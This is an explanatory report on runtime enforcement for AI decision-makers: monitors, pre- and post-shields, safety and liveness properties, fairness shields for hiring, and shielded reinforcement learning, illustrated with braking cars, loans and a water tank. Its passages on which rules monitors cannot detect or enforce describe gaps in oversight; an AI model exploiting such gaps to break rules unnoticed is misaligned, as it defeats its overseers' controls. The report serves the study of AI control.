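# Runtime enforcement of safety and fairness in AI decision systems: monitors, shields and corrective interventions

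## Supervising an AI decision-maker while it runs

Runtime enforcement means checking a system's decisions against a stated rule while the system runs, and blocking or changing any that would break the rule. Engineers first applied it to ordinary software and circuits. Over roughly the past decade, researchers have extended it to AI systems that make repeated decisions, such as controllers for cars and drones or classifiers that screen job applicants. Every decision passes through a second, usually much simpler program before taking effect, and the AI system itself stays unchanged.

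### The decision loop

Without supervision, an AI decision-maker repeats a cycle in which a situation arrives, the system picks a decision, the world changes, and the next situation arrives. Enforcement adds a step before the decision takes effect. The system's pick becomes a proposal, and a checking program compares it with the rule. The executed decision is either the proposal or a replacement.

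A self-driving car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres per second. Once a second, its controller proposes to accelerate, hold speed or brake. If braking reduces the speed by 5 metres per second each second, the car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Holding speed is safe at 65 metres, because the car will still have 45 metres left at the next decision. At 55 metres, holding speed would leave only 35 metres, too few to stop. The checking program therefore has to replace "hold" with "brake" while the obstacle is still almost three seconds away. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) make the same point about a car heading for a cliff, where the program must keep the car out of every state from which it can no longer avoid the fall.

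*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) provides the second case. A company in a bilingual country is hiring a customer service team and requires that the numbers of speakers of languages A and B differ by at most 10 percent of the team's size. Applicants arrive one by one, and a classifier recommends accepting or rejecting each of them before the later ones have applied. The checking program receives each applicant's language group, the recommendation and a penalty for overturning it, which can reflect the classifier's confidence. It doesn't receive the applicant's experience or education, because the classifier has already weighed them. A finished team of 20 can be split no more unevenly than 11 to 9, so once 11 speakers of A have offers, the program has to reject any others, however strong the recommendation.

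One wrong command can wreck the car, but the company's policy concerns its hiring record as a whole, so no single hiring decision breaks it.

### The parts and their names

The supervised AI system is the *decision-maker*, or *agent*. Enforcement methods usually treat it as a black box that proposes one decision at a time. The *specification* is the rule, stated precisely enough for a program to check, such as "the distance to the nearest obstacle never reaches zero" rather than "drive carefully". The *trace* is the recorded sequence of situations and decisions so far. For the car, it holds distances, speeds and commands. For the hiring process, it holds each applicant's group, the recommendation, the cost and the final decision.

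A *monitor* reads the trace and reports whether the specification holds, without changing anything. In an example from *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that treats driving and hiring within one framework, a monitor could report after 1,000 applicants that one group's acceptance rate is two thirds and the other's is one third. That gap is a good reason to raise an alarm, but the alarm comes too late for the applicants already rejected. An *enforcer* is any program that can block or change decisions so that the specification holds, and each such block or change is an *intervention*. Security researchers often use "monitor" for programs that also halt what they watch, but this report calls those programs enforcers.

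A *shield* is an enforcer that engineers compute from a specification and a model of the environment or of the incoming decisions. A *post-shield* checks the action the agent has chosen and either passes it on or substitutes another. A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of permitted actions before it chooses. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a post-shield works even with an agent that has finished training, because the agent needs no information about the shield. A pre-shield needs an agent that can choose from a restricted list. A hiring classifier that issues one recommendation per applicant doesn't accept such a list, so a post-shield suits it better.

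Each form can be converted into the other. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, turn any post-shield into a pre-shield by listing the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. The reverse conversion also needs a rule for picking the replacement action. How to count interventions is less obvious for a pre-shield, because it never visibly overrules the agent. Cano Córdoba counts one whenever the action that the agent would have chosen freely is missing from the list.

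The usual model of the environment is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a starting state, the actions available in each state and, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. A state of the car could be the pair (55 metres, 20 metres per second). On a wet road, the action "brake" might lead to (37.5 metres, 15 metres per second) with probability 0.95 and, if the tyres slip, to (35 metres, 20 metres per second) with probability 0.05. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that affects them.

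The model can leave out features that don't affect the rule. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article in Communications of the ACM, gives the example of a delivery drone that must not crash, where the model can omit the temperature and the destination. The hiring case needs an even simpler model. Cano and colleagues assume that every applicant comes from one fixed probability distribution over group, recommendation and cost, so earlier decisions don't affect who applies next.

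### What training and testing leave open

Training an agent well and testing it before release do not remove the need for a supervisor. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, explains why. Training data may lack rare situations that the system will meet in use. Inputs also change. For example, objects on the road may differ in shape or colour from those in the training set. Some unfamiliar inputs can be detected because the system's predictions for them vary widely, but others produce steady, confident predictions and escape detection. Tests can reveal failures but cannot establish that none remain. Engineers also cannot simply prove a learning agent safe in advance, because they do not know how it will behave and its behaviour is often partly random.

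Agents trained by *reinforcement learning* learn by trying out actions and receiving numerical rewards, so they find out that an action is dangerous by taking it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an experiment in a small grid world where an agent must cross slippery ground beside lava to reach a goal. Over five training runs, the unshielded agents reached a reasonable average reward but kept ending up in the lava throughout training. The outcome depends on the task. In a drone simulation described in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid a second, hostile drone and earned about as much reward as a shielded one, but the shielded agent never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time. A good average reward is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe, and even an unshielded agent that learns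 to behave safely has accidents before it does.

According to Cano and colleagues, existing methods guarantee fairness only on average over all runs, so a single run can still be biased. Suppose a classifier accepts each applicant with probability one half, regardless of group, and the rule allows the two groups' acceptance rates to differ by at most 0.2. With ten applicants from each group, the difference exceeds 0.2 by chance in about 26 percent of runs, but with 500 from each group it practically never does. Regulators tend to assess a company after a quarter or a year, so a guarantee that holds only on average does little for a company with few applicants in that period.

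### Why a small program can carry the guarantee

A supervisor is useful only if it deserves more trust than the system it supervises. The argument that a supervisor can deserve that trust goes back to hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may coordinate with other lights, read sensors and pedestrian buttons, and optimise traffic for the time of day and the weather, until it is too complex to verify, but the critical rules remain short. The two roads must never have green at the same time, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both must have red for a phase before green switches from one road to the other.

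For the first two rules the whole shield fits on one line. Let p be 1 when an emergency vehicle approaches, and let h and f be 1 when the controller proposes green for the highway and the farm road. The shield outputs

h′ = ¬p ∧ h  and  f′ = ¬p ∧ ¬h ∧ f,

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". An approaching emergency vehicle turns both lights red, and if the controller proposes green for both roads, only the highway gets it. Three inputs allow eight combinations, which a reader can check by hand. Four of them break a rule and come out corrected; the other four pass through unchanged. The third rule concerns the order of events, so it also requires memory of which road, if either, had green before.

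The check covers every possible controller because it does not refer to how the controller works. Bloem and colleagues point out that a shield can therefore guard a component bought from another company without access to the component's source code, and that certifiers can examine the shield, or the procedure that generates shields, instead of the complex design. For the same reason, a shield can supervise a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands.

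When a rule concerns the physical world, the model's size and accuracy both limit what a shield can do. Current methods can handle models with billions of states, but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* still lists scale among the main obstacles to real-world use. Accuracy is the more fundamental limit. The traffic-light rules refer only to signals that the shield reads directly, whereas a shield can enforce a rule against collisions only as far as its model is correct. It can keep a car out of every state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that the vision system has recognised a pedestrian, or keep the car out of a dangerous state that the model marks as harmless.

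The hiring shield is more robust in this respect. Cano and colleagues note that a poor estimate of who will apply next does not affect the fairness guarantee, but only makes the interventions more disruptive than necessary.

### Three demands on a shield

The shield must ensure that the rule holds whatever the agent proposes. This requirement alone is easy to meet, since a car that never leaves its parking space hits nothing and a company that rejects everyone has equal acceptance rates. In Cano Córdoba's general method, the shield replaces the supervised agent's decisions with those of any agent that complies with the rule.

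Such a shield defeats the purpose of having the AI system, so the second demand is that the shield disturb the agent as little as possible. The agent does some things well that nobody wrote into the specification, such as driving smoothly or judging applicants' skills, and each needless intervention puts these at risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes part of this demand. If the agent picks action π(s) in state s, and π(s) is in ∇(s), the set of actions the shield permits there, then the executed action must be π(s).

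The formula rules out unnecessary replacements, but a shield with a needlessly short list of permitted actions would still satisfy it. *Permissiveness* is a broader measure of how much of the agent's own behaviour a shield leaves unchanged. A *maximally permissive* shield never alters an agent that already complies. The *transparent shield* in Cano Córdoba's thesis illustrates the tension between safety and permissiveness, because it allows every proposed action and so enforces nothing. Classical shields are both safe and maximally permissive when the rule forbids all risk. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always be both once the rule tolerates a small probability of harm.

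The third demand is that some action always be available. A car cannot wait at speed while a program searches for an acceptable command, and Bloem and colleagues stress that their shields may neither halt the system nor delay its output. Alshiekh and colleagues accordingly count a shield as correct only if it allows at least one action at every step. To meet this demand, a shield must intervene early, as when it makes the car brake at 55 metres because no safe action would remain at 35. If no safe action exists from the start, no shield can be built, and the practical option is to relax the requirement it was meant to enforce.

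A running system can also reach a state with no safe action, for instance because the model was wrong. Designers provide a *fallback action* for this case, which limits the damage but does not restore the guarantee. The shields in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allow the action with the lowest risk. The common alternative is a predefined action such as halting.

### From security monitors to fairness shields

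By 1987 control engineers had a theory of supervisors that disable certain actions of lower-level controllers, but shields developed more directly from work in computer security. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analysed mechanisms such as firewalls, which watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to violate a policy. In *More Enforceable Security Policies*, Bauer, Ligatti and Walker added monitors that suppress single actions or insert new ones. Neither approach works for hardware that must produce an output at every time step. In 2015 Bloem and colleagues proposed the shield, which corrects a wrong output immediately. In an extended version from 2017, Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues also required the shield to return control to the system as soon as possible. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted shields to reinforcement learning the same year, and in 2018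 Fulton and Platzer published a related, independently developed method that relies on a theorem prover. Researchers first tested shields on computer games, and later in robotics and autonomous driving. The work on fairness is the most recent. In December 2024 Cano and colleagues presented their shields as the first runtime intervention to safeguard the fairness of deployed decision-makers, and *Energy Shields for Fairness* (May 2026) cites only one earlier work that enforces fairness at runtime.

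## Which rules can be checked and which can be enforced

Suppose a bank lets a classifier decide loan applications and wants a program to uphold three rules:

- The bank never approves a loan above a fixed limit.
- The bank eventually reviews every rejection.
- The bank reviews every rejection within 30 days.

A program can easily enforce the loan limit. It can never establish that the open-ended review rule has been broken. It can detect a missed 30-day review deadline, but it can prevent one only if it has some control over the reviews.

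### Safety and liveness

In 1977 the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished rules that forbid something bad from rules that demand something good. A *safety property* states that something bad never happens. Whenever a trace breaks such a rule, some finite stretch from its start, called a *prefix*, already settles the matter. As Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, define it, a rule P is a safety property if

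for every trace σ that violates P, there is a finite prefix σ′ of σ such that every trace beginning with σ′ violates P.

If the limit is 50,000 euros and the bank approves a loan of 60,000, no later decision can undo the breach.

A *liveness property* states that something good eventually happens. Formally, every finite trace can be continued in a way that satisfies the rule. The open-ended review rule is a liveness property. Even if a rejection has waited ten years, the bank could still review it tomorrow, so no finite record proves a breach.

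A 30-day deadline makes the review rule a safety property, provided that the trace records dates, because the breach is final once 30 days have passed without a review. A fixed end also ensures that a rule can be decided. For example, a company that recruits a team of 20 can decide every rule about the team's composition by the time it fills the last place.

Some rules are neither safety nor liveness properties, such as "the bank eventually reviews every rejection and never approves a loan above the limit". Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that every rule about single traces combines a safety property and a liveness property, both of which must hold. The safety part excludes every trace with a finite prefix that no continuation can make comply, and the liveness part excludes all other traces that the rule forbids. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026)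 gives a new, computer-checked proof.

### What a monitor can report

A monitor has only the trace so far, but a rule may also depend on what happens later. The monitor therefore needs three verdicts: *satisfied* if every possible continuation satisfies the rule, *violated* if every possible continuation violates it, and *undecided* otherwise. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) proves that the first two verdicts are permanent, because they already take every continuation into account.

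| Rule | Class | Can a monitor ever report "satisfied"? | Can it ever report "violated"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank never approves a loan above the limit | Safety | No | Yes |
| The bank reviews every rejection within 30 days | Safety | No | Yes |
| An outside auditor visits at least once | Liveness | Yes | No |
| The bank eventually reviews every rejection | Liveness | No | No |

For the loan limit, the best verdict the bank can get is "undecided". The audit rule is the reverse of a safety property, called a *co-safety* property, because a single visit satisfies it permanently.

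A monitor can never reach a verdict on the open-ended review rule. After any trace, the bank could still satisfy the rule by clearing its backlog and rejecting nobody else, or break it by rejecting one more applicant and never reviewing anything again, so the monitor reports "undecided" forever. Amjad and colleagues apply the same argument to the rule that a computer system must eventually acknowledge every request, and conclude that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for it.

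Researchers call a prefix *ugly* if no continuation of it can produce a verdict. On a widely used definition, a rule is *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes, so a verdict always remains possible. Every safety and co-safety property is monitorable. Some other rules have ugly prefixes on only some traces. For example, the rule "an auditor checks the bank's first decision, or audits recur forever" is satisfied as soon as an auditor checks the first decision, but if nobody checks it, no verdict can ever follow.

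A bank can break a monitorable rule without the monitor ever detecting it. The combined rule about reviews and the loan limit is monitorable because the bank could at any time approve an oversized loan and trigger a "violated" verdict. But if the bank respects the limit and never reviews a rejection, it breaks the rule without triggering that verdict. Conversely, an unmonitorable rule can have parts worth monitoring. For any rule, *Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) constructs a safety property that captures exactly the "violated" verdicts and a co-safety property that captures exactly the "satisfied" verdicts. Monitoring both yields every possible verdict. Together, the two properties also characterise the ugly prefixes, after which no verdict can be reached.

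A monitor with a model of the system can reach a verdict earlier, because the model rules out continuations that logic alone would allow. In the earlier braking example, once the car can no longer stop in time, a monitor with the braking model can report "violated", while a monitor without a model reports "undecided" until the collision. An enforcer must act earlier still, while the car can still stop. Könighofer and colleagues point out that in most work on runtime enforcement outside AI, the enforcer modifies behaviour only when the observed trace would start to violate the rule. For learning agents, they favour treating enforcement as a game against the environment.

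### Why halting enforces only safety properties

Schneider derives this limit from what an enforcer that can only halt a program is able to observe:

1. The enforcer observes one run, so the rule must classify each run on its own. This excludes rules that compare runs. "An applicant's ethnicity never influences the decision" is such a rule, because testing it requires knowing what the classifier would have decided about an otherwise identical applicant. Schneider's own example is a ban on leaking information from one variable to another.
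2. The enforcer has no access to the future, and the program may stop at any moment. If the trace so far violates the rule, the enforcer must prevent it, even if the next step would have put things right. Every continuation of a forbidden trace is therefore forbidden too.
3. The enforcer has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Every forbidden run therefore has a finite prefix that is already forbidden.

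Steps 2 and 3 together give the definition of a safety property, so an enforcer that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties. Schneider's example is an online seller. Once a customer has paid, an enforcer can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller can stop without doing anything forbidden.

Some safety properties also cannot be enforced. If a rule forbids keeping a user waiting for more than a set number of seconds, halting the program does not help, because time keeps passing. Schneider notes that the rule becomes enforceable if it counts program steps instead of seconds. The bank's 30-day rule has the same weakness, since switching off the classifier on day 29 does not make the required review happen.

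Hublet et al. distinguish *provisions*, which depend on the past and present, from *obligations*, which depend on the future. The enforcer only needs to react to the current action to enforce a provision, but for an obligation it has to act on its own initiative before the deadline. On day 29 it could forward the file to a reviewer, but that works only if the reviewer responds. The bank can avoid relying on that response by turning the obligation into a provision that no rejection letter goes out before a review.

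### Holding actions back

Ligatti and colleagues studied how much more an enforcer can do if it has options besides halting the system. They judge an enforcer by whether it is *sound*, meaning that its output always satisfies the rule, and *transparent*, meaning that a trace that already satisfies the rule comes out unchanged, or at least equivalent in meaning. By these standards, an enforcer that can only halt the system can enforce exactly those safety properties that permit the empty trace and that a program can check on every finite trace.

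An *edit automaton* can also suppress the program's actions and insert its own, so it can hold an action back while the program continues as though the action had taken effect. Suppose a confirmation must follow every payment. When the program issues "pay", the edit automaton withholds the payment. If "confirm" follows, it releases both actions in order; otherwise the payment never happens. A halting enforcer must either let the payment through, though the confirmation may never come, or stop a run that might have complied.

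Edit automata can enforce a larger class of rules, which Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. An infinite trace satisfies such a rule exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. At each of these prefixes, the automaton can release what it has withheld. The class contains every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit". It also contains rules that are neither, including many about transactions. If the output must match a compliant trace exactly, edit automata can enforce almost nothing beyond this class. The one exception is when a prefix leaves only one permissible continuation, which the automaton can compute and produce itself.

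The bank's open-ended review rule falls outside the class as soon as cases overlap. In the sequence reject 1, reject 2, review 1, reject 3, review 2, reject 4, review 3, and so on, every rejection gets its review, but at least one case is always open after the first step. An edit automaton that waits for a moment when the rule holds would therefore withhold everything forever. Ligatti and colleagues give the same pattern for programs that open and close files or other resources. If the order between different applicants doesn't matter to the bank, the enforcer can instead hold each rejection separately and release it together with its review.

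Withholding also fails when the program needs a response from outside. An enforcer cannot hold back an email until the reply arrives, because the recipient cannot reply until the email is sent.

### When every step needs an output

An enforcer for a car cannot hold actions back, because a car at speed needs its commands without delay. *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016) states the same constraint for control systems in general.

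An enforcer that cannot delay events loses the extra enforcement power of edit automata. *Layer Order Semantics for Automata-Based Cybersecurity* (2026) proves this with two events, a risk marker r and a later security challenge c, under a rule that permits "r, c" but not r alone. The enforcer must either pass r on or suppress it as soon as it arrives. Passing r on is unsound because c may never follow, and suppressing r is not transparent because c may follow and make the sequence valid.

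Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, finds a similar boundary for software agents whose actions are irreversible. A program that must approve or block each action before it takes effect can enforce exactly the safety properties that permit at least one trace and that its memory and checks can represent. It cannot enforce the payment rule, which an edit automaton can. Ray also proves that letting the program substitute a different action does not enlarge the class of properties it can enforce. Schneider's boundary therefore applies to an AI decision-maker that has to act at every step, even though a shield can correct decisions as well as block them.

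Substitution still lets an enforcer steer the system towards meeting a demand that it cannot meet immediately. *Prompt Runtime Enforcement* (Anand, Germerie Guizouarn and colleagues, 2025) uses substitution for rules that may be temporarily false. Its enforcer produces an output in every cycle and changes the system's output as little as possible. Aiming only for eventual satisfaction could postpone it indefinitely, so the paper adds a bound, k, on the number of consecutive steps for which the rule may be false.

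Suppose the bank's system takes one action per step, the rule is false while any rejection awaits review, and one review clears all waiting cases. With k = 3, the rule becomes false when the system rejects someone and may stay false for two more steps. If the system's next proposal after that isn't a review, the enforcer replaces it with one. Suppose instead that every review first requires a separate step to retrieve the files. The rule is then false for at least two steps after any rejection, so k = 2 is feasible, but an enforcer with k = 1 would have to forbid rejections. Anand and colleagues characterise the rules that an enforcer can uphold for a given k and study whether a program can compute a suitable k.

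The bound makes enforcement possible because once the condition has been false for k + 1 consecutive steps, the rule is violated and no later step can repair it. Like the 30-day deadline, prompt enforcement replaces the original requirement with a safety property, and someone has to justify the choice of bound.

### Rules that need counters and statistics

Monitors and enforcers are often *finite automata*, machines with a fixed number of states that change state as events arrive. Schneider's rule "no message may leave after the program has read a file" needs two states, one before the program reads a file and one after. Rules about rates can need infinitely many states.

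The rule that the acceptance rate must never fall below one half is a safety property, but no automaton with a fixed number of states can enforce it. After five acceptances, the bank may reject five applicants, but a sixth rejection would lower the rate to 5/11. After six acceptances, a sixth rejection is allowed because the rate would be 6/12. The automaton must therefore be in different states after five and after six acceptances, and the same reasoning applies to every other pair of numbers. A single counter is enough to enforce the rule. It records acceptances minus rejections, and the enforcer permits a rejection only while the counter is above zero.

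Schneider acknowledged that some safety properties need unbounded memory, but expected real security rules to need only modest amounts. Counters make a rule harder to analyse in advance. In Ray's example, an agent may not transfer more than a set amount per day to any recipient. This takes one counter per recipient per day, and each counter only goes up. For a class of rules built from such counters, a program can determine whether a rule is trivial. If rules may use two counters that can also go down, no general procedure can determine this. Checking rules with counters at runtime is less of an obstacle. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025) presents EnfGuard, a tool that enforces rules with aggregations, such as counts and sums, fast enough for real-time systems.

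Counting is enough to check a rule about the bank's actual record. A rule about the classifier's underlying probability of accepting each group also requires statistics, because a gap in the record may be due to chance. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors for this second kind of rule. After each decision, they output an interval for the true value with a confidence level, and the interval narrows as decisions accumulate. In experiments on lending and college admissions, each update took less than a millisecond. No finite record, however, can determine the acceptance rates over an unlimited run of decisions.

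### The objection from wrong specifications

These guarantees apply only to the rule as written, and critics can reasonably reply that writing it is the hardest part. If the bank caps each loan at 50,000 euros, the enforcer allows two loans of 30,000 to the same customer. If someone enters the cap as 5,000 by mistake, the enforcer blocks every ordinary loan. The classifier might have decided most of those cases well, so the mistake does more damage when the enforcer applies the rule reliably.

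Schneider noted that his rule about messages and files offers protection only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including those deep in the system. Rules about meaning are even harder to enforce. Ray gives the example of a ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients. Only a fallible classifier can judge whether a text contains personal data, so the enforcer inherits the classifier's errors.

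One response is to enforce fewer rules at runtime. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) proposes four conditions for enforcing a rule at runtime: the enforcer can observe the event before it happens, the rule yields a sufficiently definite answer, the organisation can tolerate the intervention, and a later review would come too late. The loan limit arguably meets all four, but "Treat applicants with respect" is too vague to meet the second.

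The objection means that a shielded system can't be called safe without qualification, but it is a weaker argument against using a shield. Developers who train a classifier also have to express what they want, through data and rewards that are harder to inspect than a one-line rule. A written rule can be tested before use. Schneider recommends deriving its consequences, trying it on scenarios and running it as a prototype. The bank could run its rule as a monitor over last year's decisions and count how many it would have blocked. This would reveal the typing error immediately, but not the split loans, because a rule that is too lax produces no interventions to investigate. Someone has to think of that case and fix it by capping each customer's total borrowing, which requires a counter.

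For software agents, *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a dedicated rule language, and Microsoft's *interwhen* automatically turns policies written in ordinary language into checking code that people can review once. For example, it turns "a refund must go to the original payment method" into a Python program that catches a refund to the wrong card. A reviewer can confirm that the code matches the policy, but the policy does not specify what to do if the customer has since closed the account.

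## Shields that block every unsafe action

An enforcer that must act at every step can uphold only safety properties, and it has to intervene while a safe action still exists. Engineers can find that moment by hand for a single braking car, but not for a system with thousands of states. In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues published a method for computing it automatically from a specification and a coarse model of the environment. The resulting shields block an action if any course of events possible in the model could then make a violation unavoidable. Rules that allow a small probability of harm need a different kind of shield.

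### A game against the environment

The method treats control as what researchers call a *safety game*. In each round, the agent picks an action, the environment picks one of the responses that the model allows, and the two choices determine the next state. The agent wins if the game never reaches an unsafe state, and otherwise the environment wins. Probabilities play no part, so a gust of wind that occurs once in a million flights counts as much as one that occurs on every flight. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, this worst-case view can be overly conservative, but it suits applications that need absolute guarantees and cases where engineers lack the data to estimate probabilities.

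A program solves the game by working backwards from the unsafe states:

1. Mark every unsafe state.
2. Mark every state in which, for each action open to the agent, the environment has a response that leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.

The unmarked states form the *winning region*, from which the agent can stay safe forever. The shield permits an action only if every possible response leads to a state in this region. Computing the region takes time proportional to the size of the game.

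In a simplified version of the braking car, the gap to an obstacle is d and the speed v is 0, 1 or 2. In each step the agent changes v by +1, 0 or −1, and then the gap shrinks by the new speed. A gap of 0 or less is a crash. After marking the crash states, the program finds only one more state to mark, d = 1 with v = 2, because braking there lowers the speed only to 1, which reduces the gap to 0. Every other state has an action that avoids the marked states, so the search stops. The safe states are d ≥ 1 at speeds 0 and 1, and d ≥ 2 at speed 2.

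The shield follows directly. It permits each action from these gaps upwards:

| Current speed | Brake (−1) | Hold (0) | Accelerate (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | not available | d ≥ 1 | d ≥ 2 |
| 1 | d ≥ 1 | d ≥ 2 | d ≥ 4 |
| 2 | d ≥ 2 | d ≥ 4 | not available |

At d = 3 and v = 1, the shield blocks accelerating, which would lead to d = 1 and v = 2. A program that checked only the next state would allow it, because the car wouldn't have hit anything yet. At d = 4 and v = 1, the shield allows accelerating, because it leads to d = 2 and v = 2, where braking twice stops the car with a gap of 1.

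So far the environment has been deterministic. Suppose the obstacle can roll one unit towards the car, once, at any moment. Until it does, every limit in the table is higher by one, and the shield blocks accelerating at d = 4 and v = 1 even if the obstacle almost never moves. If the obstacle could roll one unit closer at every step, it would eventually hit even a parked car. The program would then mark every state, and no shield would exist.

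### Rules that depend on the past

When a rule refers to earlier events, Alshiekh and colleagues translate it into a finite automaton, pair each automaton state with each state of the environment model, and solve the game on these pairs.

Their example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second, and an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each new setting for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. Its solution forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at full inflow with no outflow would add 6 litres, which takes the tank from 93 to 99 litres but from 94 to its limit. The valve must also stay open until the tank holds 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could drain the tank before the valve may open again. An engineer could work out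 these two thresholds on paper, but the program computes them automatically, and it does the same for specifications whose rules interact in less obvious ways.

Alshiekh and colleagues count the agent as the winner of the game if the real tank does something that the model rules out, because the shield has to work only in environments that fit the model.

### Three short proofs

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield is correct, never leaves the agent without an action, and interferes as little as possible.

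Correctness follows by induction. The run starts in the winning region, and every permitted action keeps it there whatever the environment does. The region contains no unsafe state, so the run never reaches one.

The shield permits at least one action in every state of the winning region. It blocks an action only if the environment has a response leading to a marked state, and step 2 of the algorithm marks exactly the states where this is true of every action. A state with no permitted action would therefore be marked, and so outside the winning region.

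The proof of minimal interference takes more work. If the shield blocks an action, some response that the model allows leads to a marked state, from which the environment can force a violation within finitely many steps. The real environment may not do so, but the shield's decisions can depend only on the model and the run so far. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore construct another environment that agrees with both and gives every response in the model a positive probability. In that environment, the blocked action carries some risk of a violation whatever the agent does afterwards, so any shield that permitted it would not guarantee safety in every environment that fits the model.

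*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) defines maximal permissiveness in terms of strategies, which assign a set of permitted actions to every possible history. A strategy is *winning* if it always permits at least one action and every run it allows is safe. A winning strategy is *maximally permissive* if it allows every run that any winning strategy allows. A shield that never lets the car exceed speed 1 can be winning, but it isn't maximally permissive, because it rules out accelerating at d = 4 and then braking twice.

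A safety game has a single most permissive shield because the actions permitted by different safe shields can be combined. Any two safe shields keep the agent in the winning region, so a shield that permits every action either of them permits also keeps it there. Combining shields this way can fail for a liveness rule such as "the car eventually parks". Driving for one more step is always acceptable, but a shield that permits it at every step allows the car to drive forever. Combining can also fail when a rule allows some risk, because several small risks can add up to an unacceptable one.

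A maximally permissive shield does not intervene if the agent's actions are safe under every environment behavior the model allows. It will still intervene if the agent has avoided harm only by luck. Maximal permissiveness also doesn't reflect how disruptive each intervention is, so other measures are needed for that.

### Correcting an agent that is still learning

At d = 3 and v = 1, a pre-shield offers the car's controller only "hold" and "brake", while a post-shield replaces "accelerate" if the controller proposes it. In the simplest construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, the replacement is an arbitrary safe action, fixed in advance for each case. They recommend that the controller instead submit a ranking, such as accelerate, hold, brake. The shield then executes the first safe action on the list, here "hold", and chooses its own action only if every listed action is unsafe.

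For an agent in training, a replacement creates a bookkeeping problem. The agent estimates the value of each action from the rewards that follow it, but after an intervention the reward results from an action that it didn't propose. It should credit the reward to the action that the shield executed. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to treat the blocked proposal:

- The agent records a penalty for "accelerate" and learns to avoid it in that state, without ever having crashed.
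- The agent records the same reward for "accelerate" as for "hold", since proposing either has the same effect. It then has no reason to stop proposing "accelerate".

In both cases the shield has to stay in place after training. A penalty discourages the agent from proposing unsafe actions but doesn't guarantee that it will stop.

A pre-shield avoids the bookkeeping, since the agent executes what it chooses. Several common learning algorithms have "masked" versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. The drawback is that the agent learns nothing about the actions it never gets to try. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect in a two-player version of the computer game Snake, where a player loses by running into the other snake or into itself. They trained one agent without a shield and three with one. Two of the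 three also received a penalty of 100 points for every action that the shield blocked. Each agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with one:

| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalties | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalties | 741 | 925 |

The agents that trained behind a shield came to depend on it, and penalties only partly corrected this. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the penalties came too early. The shield penalised moves that might lead to a collision later, whereas the unshielded agent experienced the collisions themselves. With the shield switched on, all four agents did about equally well. An operator who plans to remove the shield after training should therefore expect a less safe agent than one trained without a shield.

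Shielding can preserve the convergence guarantees of learning algorithms. Many algorithms provably converge to an optimal policy in any Markov decision process, and the environment and shield together form such a process under two conditions. The shield must always choose replacement actions in the same way, and if the safety rule depends on the past, the agent must be able to observe the shield's memory. In the water tank, proposing "close" one second after the valve opened has no effect because the shield overrides it, but proposing it five seconds later may succeed. An agent that observes only the water level cannot distinguish these two situations.

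### The experiments of 2017

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields in simulation:

| Task | Rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A robot visits marked areas of a small grid in a set order | Hit no wall or moving opponent; in one grid, stay on a bomb for at most two steps in a row | Only unshielded agents broke the rules; shielded ones tended to learn faster |
| A car drives around a block | Hit no wall | The unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training; the shielded one never crashed and learned faster |
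| A submarine collects divers in the Atari game Seaquest | Surface before the oxygen runs out; with enough oxygen, don't surface without divers | The shielded agent broke no rules and scored about the same |
| A controller saves energy in the water tank | Keep the level within limits; hold each valve setting for three seconds | All agents found an optimal policy, the shielded ones in much less time |

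The models were small. The car's shield had only one input, which was the side on which a wall was closer than 60 pixels, in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. The agent was a neural network that steered by exact position and heading. The program computed the car's shield in two seconds and the water tank's in less than one.

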